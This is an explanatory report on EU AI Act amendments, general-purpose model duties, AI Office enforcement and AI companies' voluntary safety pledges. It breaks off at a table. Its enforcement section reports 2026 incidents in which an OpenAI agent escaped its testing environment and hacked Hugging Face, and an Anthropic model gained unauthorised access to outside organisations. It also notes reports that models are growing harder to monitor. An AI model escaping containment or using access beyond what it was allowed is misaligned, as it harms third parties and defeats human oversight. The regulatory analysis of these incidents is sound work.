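The delay also benefits providers of systems first sold in 2025, which were already exempt under the original Act. A provider can now completely redesign such a system until 1 December 2027 without losing the exemption. Previously, a significant change in November 2026, for example, would have triggered the full duties.

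Lawmakers treated public authorities differently because they wanted those authorities to be more accountable. The amendment kept the 2030 deadline for their older systems, which limits how long the delay can matter in the public sector. Even so, if Company A's system is intended for public authorities, they can use it for more than two and a half years before it must meet the high-risk requirements. Under the original dates, it would have had to meet them from the start.

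### What ends the exemption

The exemption's practical effect depends on what counts as a significant change. According to the European Commission's text of recital 177, the term means essentially the same as "substantial modification". The Act defines that as a change that the provider did not plan for in its initial conformity assessment (the check that a system meets the requirements before sale) and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. This definition is hard to apply to exempt systems, because a provider that never had to do a conformity assessment has no list of planned changes to compare against. In November 2025 the Commission said it was preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

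Software changes often, so Company A will probably want to replace the language model inside its CV screener within a few years. If that counts as a significant change, the exemption will end fairly soon. A narrower reading of "significant change" could let the exemption continue through years of smaller updates. The exemption is more likely to last for physical products, since a manufacturer may sell the same lift component for a decade or more, although the product-safety laws for lifts still apply to it.

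The exemption also creates poor incentives. A provider close to finishing a product has a reason to launch before December 2027, even if a few more months of testing would improve it. Later, the provider may avoid a redesign that would make the system fairer or more accurate, because the redesign could require it to comply in full. Customers may counteract these incentives. For example, a large employer worried about discrimination claims might insist on a system that meets the Act's requirements even if the system is exempt. Lewis Silkin advises companies not to treat the extra time as a reason to delay, since the documentation and risk management take a long time to build.

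The European Commission told lawmakers in November 2025 that it did not expect its proposal to alter the Act's effect on fundamental rights, because the amendments changed neither which systems were regulated nor the requirements for them. This was correct for the categories of system in the proposal, but not for individual products. A hiring tool launched between August 2026 and December 2027 would have had to meet the requirements under the original Act, but now it may never have to. Nobody yet knows how many such tools there will be, or how many would have treated applicants better if their makers had had to comply.

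## Which AI Act duties were reworded, narrowed or added?

The July 2026 amendment moved dates and also changed what some AI Act duties require and which products they cover. Parliament and the Council kept two duties that the Commission had wanted to lift from companies, but weakened them. They narrowed the rules for AI in products, especially machinery, more than the Commission had proposed. They also added two bans and gave the AI Office detailed powers to inspect and fine companies.

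The table compares the original Act with the proposal in the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) and with the final law published in the Official Journal of the European Union. "Deployers" are organisations that use an AI system in their work.

| Subject | 2024 Act | Commission proposal, 2025 | Final law, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff AI literacy (Article 4) | Companies take measures to ensure a sufficient level, as best they can | Commission and governments encourage companies to do so | Companies take measures to support literacy; no specific level guaranteed |
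| Systems their provider judges not high-risk | Provider registers them in an EU database | No registration | Registration with fewer details |
| Sensitive data for bias checks (Article 4a) | Providers of high-risk systems, if strictly necessary | Also deployers, and providers of any AI system or model, if necessary | Same groups as proposed, if strictly necessary |
| Safety component | Part with a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property | No change | Narrower meaning of "safety function" |
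| AI in machinery | High-risk requirements apply directly | No change | Commission writes matching requirements into machinery law |
| Overlap with product law (Article 2(13)) | Companies may combine procedures | No new power | Commission can limit duplicate duties |
| Small mid-caps | No special relief | Simpler documents, lower maximum fines | Same, except for fines on banned practices |
| Marking by existing AI content generators | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 February 2027 | From 2 December 2026 |
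| AI that makes non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | No specific ban | No specific ban | Banned from 2 December 2026 |
| AI Office's supervision of AI systems | Systems whose provider also made the underlying model | Sole supervisor; adds AI in very large platforms | Also covers corporate groups; more exceptions; powers set out in the law |

### Two duties that lawmakers kept

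The Commission argued that a single AI literacy duty did not suit every company and burdened small ones. It therefore proposed that public bodies merely encourage training. Parliament and the Council left the duty with companies but made its goal less demanding.

A recruitment agency might give its staff a one-hour course on a CV-screening tool, after which many of them still don't realise that the tool's scores can be wrong. Under the old wording, an inspector could ask whether the agency had done its best to bring staff to a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now the agency can cite the course, though an agency that offers no training or other support still breaks the law. The change is limited because the 2024 duty already required only a company's best efforts. Lawmakers also kept the separate requirement that deployers of high-risk systems assign trained people to oversee them.

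The registration duty covers systems that are used in an Annex III area, such as hiring, but that their provider judges not to be high-risk. Article 6(3) allows this judgment if, for example, the system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. The 2024 Act required the provider to write down its assessment and register the system in an EU database. The Commission proposed to drop the registration and keep the written assessment. Authorities could request the assessment, but they would first have to know that the system existed.

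The final law keeps the registration but no longer requires providers to include a short summary of why they consider the system not to be high-risk or a list of the countries where it is available. Providers must still state the system's purpose and the exemption they rely on. A journalist could therefore learn from the entry that the maker of a CV-sorting tool considers the tool's task "narrow", but not why. National authorities can still ask for the full assessment.

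### Sensitive data for finding bias

A company may need data on people's ethnicity to check whether an AI system treats ethnic groups differently, but the GDPR generally forbids it to use such data. The 2024 Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems. The Commission wanted to extend the exception to deployers and to all other AI systems and models, and to relax the test from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

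Lawmakers accepted the wider group but restored the strict test for everyone. In March, the European Parliament had asked for that test to apply only to providers of high-risk systems. Everyone other than those providers may use sensitive data only to tackle biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination.

For example, a town hall that uses software to score permit applications could now use data on applicants' ethnicity to check the scores for bias, if synthetic or anonymised data would not work. It would have to restrict access to the data, keep it from other organisations, and delete it once it had corrected the bias. The change loosens data protection, but it could also expose discrimination that nobody could otherwise measure. The town hall doesn't have to run the check unless another law requires it. Even providers of high-risk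 systems, who have been allowed to use such data since July 2026, won't have to look for bias until the high-risk rules start.

### Safety components and machinery

AI in an Annex I product is high-risk only if the product needs an outside safety assessment and the AI is either a safety component or the product itself. Under the new definition, a component has a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, automation or quality control does not have a safety function.

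The definition of a safety component would cover lift software that stops the doors from closing on a passenger, but not software that shortens waiting times. The waiting-time software would still be a safety component if its failure could endanger passengers, whatever its provider intended. The narrowing is therefore fairly modest, and some of it only clarifies the old definition. A separate change excludes products that need an outside assessment only for reasons unrelated to health and safety, such as radio interference.

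The change for machinery is larger, because the final law moved the machinery law, and only that one, from Section A to Section B of Annex I, the AI Act's list of product laws. The Act's high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A laws, alongside the product law. Almost none of the Act applies directly to products under Section B laws, which include those on civil aviation, and the EU instead writes similar requirements into each product law. In March, Parliament had voted to move all twelve Section A laws to Section B, including those on toys, lifts and medical devices.

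The Commission must now add AI requirements to the machinery law, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. The requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, data quality, human oversight and reporting serious incidents, and give a consistent level of protection. If the Commission does this well and on time, makers of industrial robots will have similar duties under a different law. If it is late, the AI Act's requirements will not automatically apply in the meantime. Parliament's version would have avoided that gap by treating the Act's requirements as part of the machinery law from the start.

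For the eleven product laws left in Section A, the Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where companies can skip an AI Act duty because product law already provides equal or better protection. Parliament or the Council can block its decision. Lawmakers added this power, which appeared in neither the Commission's proposal nor Parliament's March amendments. It looks like a compromise between moving the eleven laws and leaving them alone.

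Suppose the law on medical devices matches the AI Act on risk management but not on checking training data for bias. The Commission could then lift the risk-management duty from the maker of an AI system that reads X-rays, but not the duty to check the data. The power covers most duties of providers, importers and distributors, so the Commission could remove many of them if it interprets equal protection loosely.

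### Relief for smaller firms

The 2024 Act already let small and medium-sized companies submit simpler technical documents, and the amendment extends this to small mid-caps, which are somewhat larger. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies simplify parts of their quality management system, which only firms with fewer than ten employees could do before, provided they have no partner or linked enterprises. Lawmakers added this condition to the Commission's proposal. The EU's size limits already count the staff and turnover of linked companies, so a small subsidiary of a large group would not have qualified anyway. The condition therefore affects firms that have such ties but are still small or medium-sized when the linked companies are counted.

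The change to fines could matter more. For a small mid-cap with an annual turnover of €100 million, the maximum fine for breaching the high-risk rules used to be €15 million, because the limit was €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever was higher. The lower figure now applies, so the maximum is €3 million. The Commission wanted the same relief for banned practices, but lawmakers refused, so the company could still be fined up to €35 million for those.

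### New bans and stronger duties on suppliers

The first new ban covers AI that generates realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without that person's explicit consent. The second covers AI that generates child sexual abuse material. Parliament had proposed a ban on non-consensual images and video in March, and the final law added audio and child sexual abuse material.

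A provider breaks these bans by selling a system designed to make such material, like a "nudification" app. It also breaks them by selling a general system without reasonable safeguards if users can readily get it to produce the material. For example, an image generator with no effective filters is illegal if it makes fake nudes of real people on request, even if its provider never intended that use. A provider that uses state-of-the-art filters and fixes the gaps that users report would normally comply, even if somebody later retrains the model to get around the filters.

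Deployers break the bans only if they use a system for the purpose of making such material. The Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional reasons. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate therefore doesn't breach the AI Act, though this may be a crime under national law. The bans do not cover cartoons of adults. The ban on child abuse material also exempts authorised police work and safety testing.

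The amendment also strengthens the duty of AI companies to help those who turn their AI into a high-risk system. For example, if a recruitment firm adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants, the firm becomes the provider of a high-risk system, and the chatbot's maker must help it comply. The amendment specifies that this help includes information on known limitations and failure modes and, where relevant, access for testing. It also sets fines for refusing. The maker can still avoid the duty by clearly stating that its chatbot must not be turned into a high-risk system. The duty takes effect at the same time as the other high-risk rules.

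### The AI Office as a supervisor

The 2024 Act let the AI Office supervise an AI system if the same company had developed both the system and the general-purpose model it runs on. A typical case is a chatbot that runs on its developer's own model. The amendment makes the AI Office the only supervisor of these systems and extends its role to systems whose model was made by another company in the same group. It also puts the office in charge of AI built into very large online platforms and search engines.

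National authorities remain responsible for some of these systems when they are used in sensitive sectors, such as critical infrastructure and the courts, or are part of Annex I products. They also supervise companies that build on another company's model, such as a start-up that uses a larger developer's language model to make a hiring tool.

Parliament and the Council wrote the AI Office's powers into the law, although the Commission had planned to specify them later through implementing acts. The office's officials can enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff, and order it to explain its AI systems and give access to them. They can also impose fines and, if a company ignores an order, daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover.

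The AI Office can fine companies for more kinds of breach than the Act specifies for national authorities. The Act's list of breaches that carry fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover omits some duties, including AI literacy. The AI Office can impose these fines for breaching any provision that applies to a company it supervises. A large developer could receive such a fine for neglecting staff AI literacy, while most other companies would face whatever penalty their national law sets.

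Central supervision avoids the GDPR's dependence on the authority in a company's home country, but it sends many important cases to one body, the AI Office. A national authority that suspects a breach can ask the office to act. The office must reply within four months, but the law sets no deadline for finishing the case. The European Commission estimated in 2025 that its proposal would require 53 full-time staff, 15 of whom could come from existing teams. The final law calls for "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the EU's budget process.

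### Which objections lawmakers met

The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) adopted a joint opinion on the Commission's proposal on 20 January 2026, while lawmakers could still change it. In a press release the next day, EDPB and EDPS (2026) supported making the Act easier to apply but warned that several changes would weaken people's protection. The table compares their main requests with the final law. It also draws on a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on the EU Digital Omnibus on AI*.

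| Request | Outcome in the final law |
|---|---|
| Keep companies' duty on AI literacy | Partly met: duty kept, with a lower aim |
| Keep registration of systems judged not high-risk | Mostly met: two details removed |
| Allow sensitive data only if strictly necessary and the bias is serious enough | Mostly met: strict test restored, with limits on the type of bias |
| Involve data protection authorities in the AI Office's regulatory sandbox | Mostly met: authorities take part, but the EDPB gets no advisory role |
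| Protect these authorities' independence when they obtain documents through market surveillance authorities | Met |
| State in an article, not just a recital, that the AI Office does not supervise EU institutions' own AI | Not met: only a recital says so |
| Keep the original dates where possible, especially for transparency | Met for most transparency duties; not met for high-risk systems |

The two bodies got much of what they asked for, although Parliament and national governments may have had their own reasons for agreeing. The bodies made a strong case for keeping registration, arguing that dropping it would tempt providers to claim the exemption without proper analysis, and that the savings were too small to justify that risk. Their unmet request about EU institutions matters little in practice, because another article of the Act already makes the EDPS the supervisor of those institutions.

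Nine civil-society organisations, including EDRi, Amnesty International and Access Now, criticised the final deal in a joint analysis, which AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* summarises. They welcomed the decision to keep the registration duty but objected that the public would have less information for checking providers' claims. This criticism is fair, because the summary of reasons was the most useful part of the entry for checking those claims.

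On machinery, they argue that a law written for physical safety may not cover how AI sets the pace of work, assigns tasks or monitors workers. The final text partly supports this argument, because the AI Act requires employers to tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, but the Commission does not have to copy that duty into machinery law. However, systems that evaluate workers or assign tasks based on their behaviour are also high-risk under Annex III, and moving the machinery law does not change that. The loss is therefore greatest for AI that affects workers only through the way a machine operates.

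The organisations also fear that the exception for bias checks will make the use of sensitive data routine, particularly if the proposed GDPR changes pass. The conditions are strict as written, but a company decides for itself whether it meets them, without prior approval. The safeguard therefore depends on data protection authorities checking the company's records, and many authorities are short of staff.

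The groups also criticized the new bans, although they consider the harms real and severe. They object that lawmakers added the bans late to a law presented as technical simplification, when the Act already provides for regular reviews of banned practices. But a review cannot ban anything, so waiting for one would probably have taken longer. Their stronger complaint is that lawmakers reopened the list of bans and still left emotion recognition used on migrants legal.

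More broadly, the groups worry that reopening a law before it applies gives powerful companies a second chance to weaken it. Once the Commission had reopened the Act, the machinery change and the narrower definition of a safety component became possible, but so did the new bans. The Commission had proposed none of the three.

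## Why did the duties on general-purpose AI models start on time?

The AI Act's chapter on general-purpose AI models kept both its original dates. Its duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, just after lawmakers had postponed the high-risk rules. The best explanation is that companies could meet these duties without waiting for harmonised standards. They had a Code of Practice instead, which independent experts wrote in just over nine months.

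### What providers have to do

Providers of general-purpose models must document how they built and tested their models, and give the companies that build on them the information they need. They must also adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. The Commission adopted a template for this summary in July 2025, according to *Commission presents template for General-Purpose AI model providers* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection authority (IDPC). Large developers must name the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, measured by volume of content, but not individual pages. Providers of free, open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties but not from those on copyright and training content.

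If a model has systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, assess and reduce the risks of large-scale harm, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft and tampering. These risks include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The maker of a small email-drafting model must publish a training summary but doesn't have to test whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon.

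### Who counts as a provider

The Act defines a general-purpose model by its ability to perform a wide range of tasks, but it does not specify how wide. Two weeks before the duties began, the Commission published guidelines that set a numerical threshold. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said the guidelines would provide legal certainty about who must comply, according to EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025).

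The number measures computing power. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its developer used more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic) to train it and it can generate language, as PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* reports. The guidelines also cover models that turn text into images or video. For common language models, a developer can estimate the total with a simple formula:

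training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the values that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens takes about 8.4 × 10²² FLOP, just under the threshold. Training it on 15 trillion tokens instead takes 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and the developer becomes a provider with duties.

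| Training compute | Usual result |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²³ FLOP | No duties under this chapter |
| More than 10²³ FLOP | Duties for all general-purpose models |
| More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Extra duties, because the Act presumes systemic risk |
| Changing a model with more than a third of its original compute | The company making the change becomes a provider |

A start-up that adapts the larger model in the example would become a provider only if it used more than 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP, and few companies that adapt models use nearly that much compute.

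The final guidelines set the general threshold ten times higher than the 10²² FLOP the Commission had consulted on in April 2025, which excludes many small developers. But the threshold is only a guide. A model that only transcribes speech stays outside the chapter however much compute its developer used. The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as having systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

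The thresholds depend on companies counting honestly. In a November 2026 letter, three civil-society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, urged EU leaders to pay for independent checks of claims about compute and test results. The letter, summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), points out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.

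### How the Code of Practice changed

The Act called for a code by 2 May 2025. Work began on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 participants from companies, universities and civil society. Independent chairs and vice-chairs published three drafts between November and March. They published the final version on 10 July 2025, ten weeks late and 23 days before the duties applied. The chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers, while the chapter on safety and security is only for those whose models have systemic risk.

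The list of risks shrank between drafts. The first draft named six: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and large-scale discrimination. By March 2025 the chairs had cut the compulsory list to cyberattacks, weapons, loss of control and manipulation, and had moved illegal discrimination to a list of risks that companies might consider. The final Code keeps the same four compulsory risks. It also requires signatories to search systematically for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights, but each company judges whether what it finds is systemic, so it can set aside discrimination much more easily than weapons.

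Automated AI research remains in the Code only as a capability that could be a source of other risks. This choice now looks more important than it did in 2025. On 9 October 2026 the scientific panel held a special meeting on loss of control and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

The first draft of the Code left most details of outside evaluation open. The March draft asked companies to get an independent assessment of systemic risks before release, unless they could show that the model was sufficiently safe. The final Code requires outsiders to evaluate the model itself, which is a narrower task than assessing all its risks. A company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches early and finds no qualified evaluator. The second exception could be easy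 to meet while qualified evaluators are scarce. The AI Office has since held a workshop on the qualifications and independence evaluators need, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*.

The reporting rules became more precise between the first draft and the final Code. The Act requires providers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the first draft set no detailed timetable. The final Code allows two days for a first report on serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. Signatories must also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, of which the public gets at most a summary. This report is due by the model's release, or up to 15 working days later if the signatory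 has good reason and sends an interim version.

Taken together, the later versions cover fewer named risks but give companies clearer instructions on the ones that remain.

### Who signed

By the day before the duties applied, 26 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and criticised the copyright rules as overreach. Meta refused to sign. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. No Chinese developer had signed.

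Companies that refuse to sign the Code still have the same legal duties. Meta, which refused, has to show in some other way that it complies. The Commission warned that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. The AI Office said it would treat signatories as acting in good faith during the first year, even if they had not yet carried out every commitment.

### The AI Office's first four months of enforcement

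Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, describes supervision in the first year, before August 2026, as very cooperative. He reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

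The Commission has not named the recipients. Virkkunen said the requests on safety and security did not go to every provider, because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some (Nemko Digital, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*, 2026). More than 30 companies received separate requests about copyright. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which broke the story, calls these an avalanche. Companies have good reason to answer, because the Commission can fine a provider just for refusing (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

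The European Commission finished its rules of procedure on 20 July, 13 days before it needed them. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand as much access to a model as the provider's own employees have, including to its weights (the trained parameters), and make the provider switch off logs that would reveal what inspectors are testing. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence at first sight points to a breach, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. A provider facing a fine gets at least 21 days to respond to the preliminary findings.

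The AI Office soon faced a harder case after two incidents. In the summer of 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. In the other incident, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman told AI companies to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could withdraw or recall models in extreme cases.

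By 9 October the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic, dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reports. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a blog's account of a Euronews report. The office has since asked about every case in which a model breached containment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies changed afterwards. The scientific panel contributed some of these questions, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. In November the Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, as Uuk notes.

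On 6 December the Commission was still assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic, and had announced no formal proceedings or fines against any general-purpose model provider. Formal investigations could open that month, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*.

### Does the Act cover an agent that escapes during testing?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers who doubt the Commission has a case point to the Act's research exemption. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before its provider puts it on the market. If an escaped agent ran on an unreleased model, a court could decide that the Act did not yet apply. Testing "in real world conditions" is not exempt, but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose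 outside the laboratory, and an accidental break-in does not fit that definition well.

The Commission can respond by citing Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's development as well as from its sale or use. The word "development" would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also ends at release, so if a company later sells the model, its risk assessment should account for an escape during testing, and the AI Office can ask whether it did. The Commission's case is therefore fairly strong if the model was already on sale or went on sale later, but much weaker if the company never released it.

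The Digital SME Alliance, a lobby group for smaller technology firms, complained that the first autonomous intrusion came just days before the Commission could fine anyone. Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* quotes its criticism of Europe's "silence". The duties already applied in July 2026, but a company could argue that the Commission cannot punish a breach that ended before its power to fine began in August. The Commission could more easily penalise poor safeguards that continued after that.

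OpenAI reported the Hugging Face hack to the EU, but *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) argues that the Act may not have required it to. The Act's definition of a serious incident covers deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of fundamental rights. A hack of a software platform might cause none of these. The Code, which OpenAI signed, names cyberattacks. If courts read the Act narrowly, the AI Office could therefore get information about escapes through the voluntary Code that it would not get under the Act.

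A broad reading of the exemption would narrow the chapter's scope without an amendment. Developers often test their most capable models for months before release, and the incidents of 2026 show that a model can do damage outside the company during that time.

### Why the dates held

Comparing four groups of duties in the AI Act helps to separate the possible reasons.

| Duties | One central regulator | Few companies covered | Relies on harmonised standards | Started on the original date |
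|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banned practices | No | No | No | Yes |
| General-purpose models | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Transparency, such as labelling deepfakes | No | No | No | Yes, except marking by existing generators |
| High-risk systems | No | No | Yes | No |

A central regulator made things simpler. The AI Office has sole authority to enforce the general-purpose chapter, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026), so nobody had to wait for 27 governments to appoint and fund authorities. The office also sent its first requests within weeks, without the disputes between national regulators that slowed GDPR cases. But the bans and transparency duties also started on time, even though national authorities share their enforcement, and the general-purpose duties applied for a year before the AI Office could enforce them.

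The AI Office was also short of staff. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. A staff shortage alone therefore doesn't explain why lawmakers postponed other rules but not these.

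The small number of companies probably helped the chairs finish the Code, since the AI Office could talk to each major developer. But it cannot be essential to starting on time, because the bans also started on time and apply to almost every organisation that makes or uses AI. A few rich companies can also organise against a rule more easily than thousands of small ones can.

The Code is the most convincing reason the duties started on time. Its chairs could choose between competing views and publish a text, while European standards bodies need broad agreement among their members. Those bodies still had not finished most of the high-risk standards. The experience with the transparency duties fits this explanation. They also came with a code, which more than 180 organisations had signed when the duties began, and they started on schedule for new systems even though they covered many companies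 and involved several regulators.

This comparison is limited because it covers only four groups of duties, and because the high-risk rules are heavier than the others, requiring a provider to show that its system complies before selling it. The late standards also did not make a delay inevitable, since the Commission could have written its own specifications for high-risk systems.

The Omnibus also came too late to postpone the start of the general-purpose duties, which had applied for more than three months when the Commission proposed it. In July 2025, more than 40 large European firms had asked for a two-year pause covering both chapters, but the Commission refused. The Commission could still have used the Omnibus to delay its own power to fine, which was due to begin nine months later, but Lawfare notes that the proposal did not change those enforcement powers.

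A less flattering explanation is that the duties had become mild enough for companies to accept. Some evidence supports this. The Commission raised the compute threshold tenfold, the chairs shortened the list of risks, and companies got a year without fines and extra time to make older models comply. These concessions probably helped persuade most large American developers to sign.

Concessions to companies do not explain well why these duties started on time while the high-risk rules were delayed. The Act's duties on general-purpose models stayed the same, and the final Code still requires outside evaluation in most cases and sets firm deadlines for reporting incidents. Meta rejected the Code, yet the Commission did not postpone the duties to win it over. Lawmakers softened the high-risk rules in 2026 but delayed them anyway. However, companies have not yet had to accept a fine or an order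 to withdraw a model. The Commission's decision on OpenAI and Anthropic could be the first real test of whether they will.

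## Did AI companies do what they publicly promised governments?

AI companies have kept only some of the promises they made to governments. By the end of 2024, sixteen companies had given public evidence that they had done about half of what they promised the White House. Sixteen companies, many of them the same, promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework, and ten had done so by March 2025. None of the other six published one in the rest of 2025. It is too early to judge a third set of promises, made at the White House in September 2026, because the first deadline is 31 December.

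Since no regulator enforces these promises, outsiders have to judge them mostly from what the companies choose to publish.

| Pledge | Made to | Companies | Main promise | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | US government | 7 at first, 16 by July 2024 | Test models, protect them and inform the public | None; companies said they would start at once |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | UK and South Korea | 16 at first, 20 by February 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Paris summit, 10–11 February 2025 |
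| White House Accord on Super Intelligence, September 2026 | US government | 6 | Set up internal controls, audits and board oversight | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |

### What the companies signed

The White House commitments consist of eight promises. The companies said they would test their models for dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect their model weights from theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also said they would help people recognise AI-generated images and audio, report publicly on what their models can and cannot do, research AI's risks to society, and use AI on problems such as climate change. The companies intended to keep all eight promises until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

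The Seoul commitments, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), are more specific about dangerous models. Each company must set thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be "intolerable", explain how it will keep risks below them, and say what it will do if it fails. In the extreme case, companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, in Paris, showing how they were meeting these commitments.

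Each company sets its own thresholds and so decides how strict its promise is, though the text says "it should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Companies may change their approach if they publicly explain why. They may withhold details that would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets, if the harm would outweigh the benefit to society, but they should still share those details with governments or other trusted bodies.

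### How the White House commitments scored

Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all sixteen signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, presented in 2025 at AIES, an academic conference on AI, ethics and society. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, using the commitments' own wording. Two of the researchers separately looked for evidence in what each company had published by 31 December 2024, and gave a point for each item where they found enough. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

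The average score was about 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The table gives some of the best and worst items.

| Promise | Companies with enough public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 |
| Join a forum for sharing information | 16 |
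| Report uses the model is unsuitable for | 15 |
| Share information with other companies | 9 |
| Share information with governments | 2 |
| Test for all the types of risk listed | 2 |
| Run a programme to detect insider threats | 1 |
| Help citizens understand AI | 0 |

Companies did best on promises that took little effort to keep or helped them sell their products. Developers already want customers to know what their models can do, for example. All sixteen companies got the point for joining a forum because they belonged to a consortium set up by a US government agency, whether or not they shared anything there.

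Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%, and eleven scored zero. Somebody who steals the weights can run the model without its developer's safeguards. Companies scored highest on labelling AI-generated content, averaging 92%, but half of them made no audio or image models, and most of those got the points automatically. The eight that did make such models averaged 84%.

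A zero means that the researchers found too little public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Companies have a reason to withhold details of their security, because describing their defences may help attackers. That is a weaker excuse for the commitment on public reporting, because the companies had promised to publish. Even OpenAI, which had the best overall score, lost points on this commitment because the researchers did not find adequate reporting of its flagship model's limitations or of the uses it was suited to.

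Some scores may also be too generous. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organisations, although they note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. The commitment didn't specify what protecting children required, so they gave credit for any reasonable step.

The commitments also fitted some companies badly. Several signatories hardly develop models of their own, so we learn little about them from a zero for protecting model weights. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company that never built one could argue that the promises never applied to it. The researchers scored every company's flagship model anyway.

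The study also cannot show how much the pledge changed what companies did. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 scored 69% on average, against 45% for the eight that signed that September. Wang and colleagues suspect that the earlier group's normal practices were already closer to the commitments. If so, part of a high score reflects work the company would have done anyway.

### Who published a safety framework

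The Seoul deadline seems to have led more companies to publish safety frameworks. In September 2024, *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted only four, from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Magic, a coding start-up that had not yet signed the Seoul commitments. By March 2025 there were twelve, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models and helped to develop the idea of safety frameworks. Any company in METR's count that missed the deadline, set for the Paris summit, was therefore at most seven weeks late.

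Four more companies had joined the pledge on 7 February 2025, days before the summit, as MLex (2025) reported. They were Magic, Nvidia and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.AI. The next table shows the status of all twenty companies in December 2025, based on the list in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
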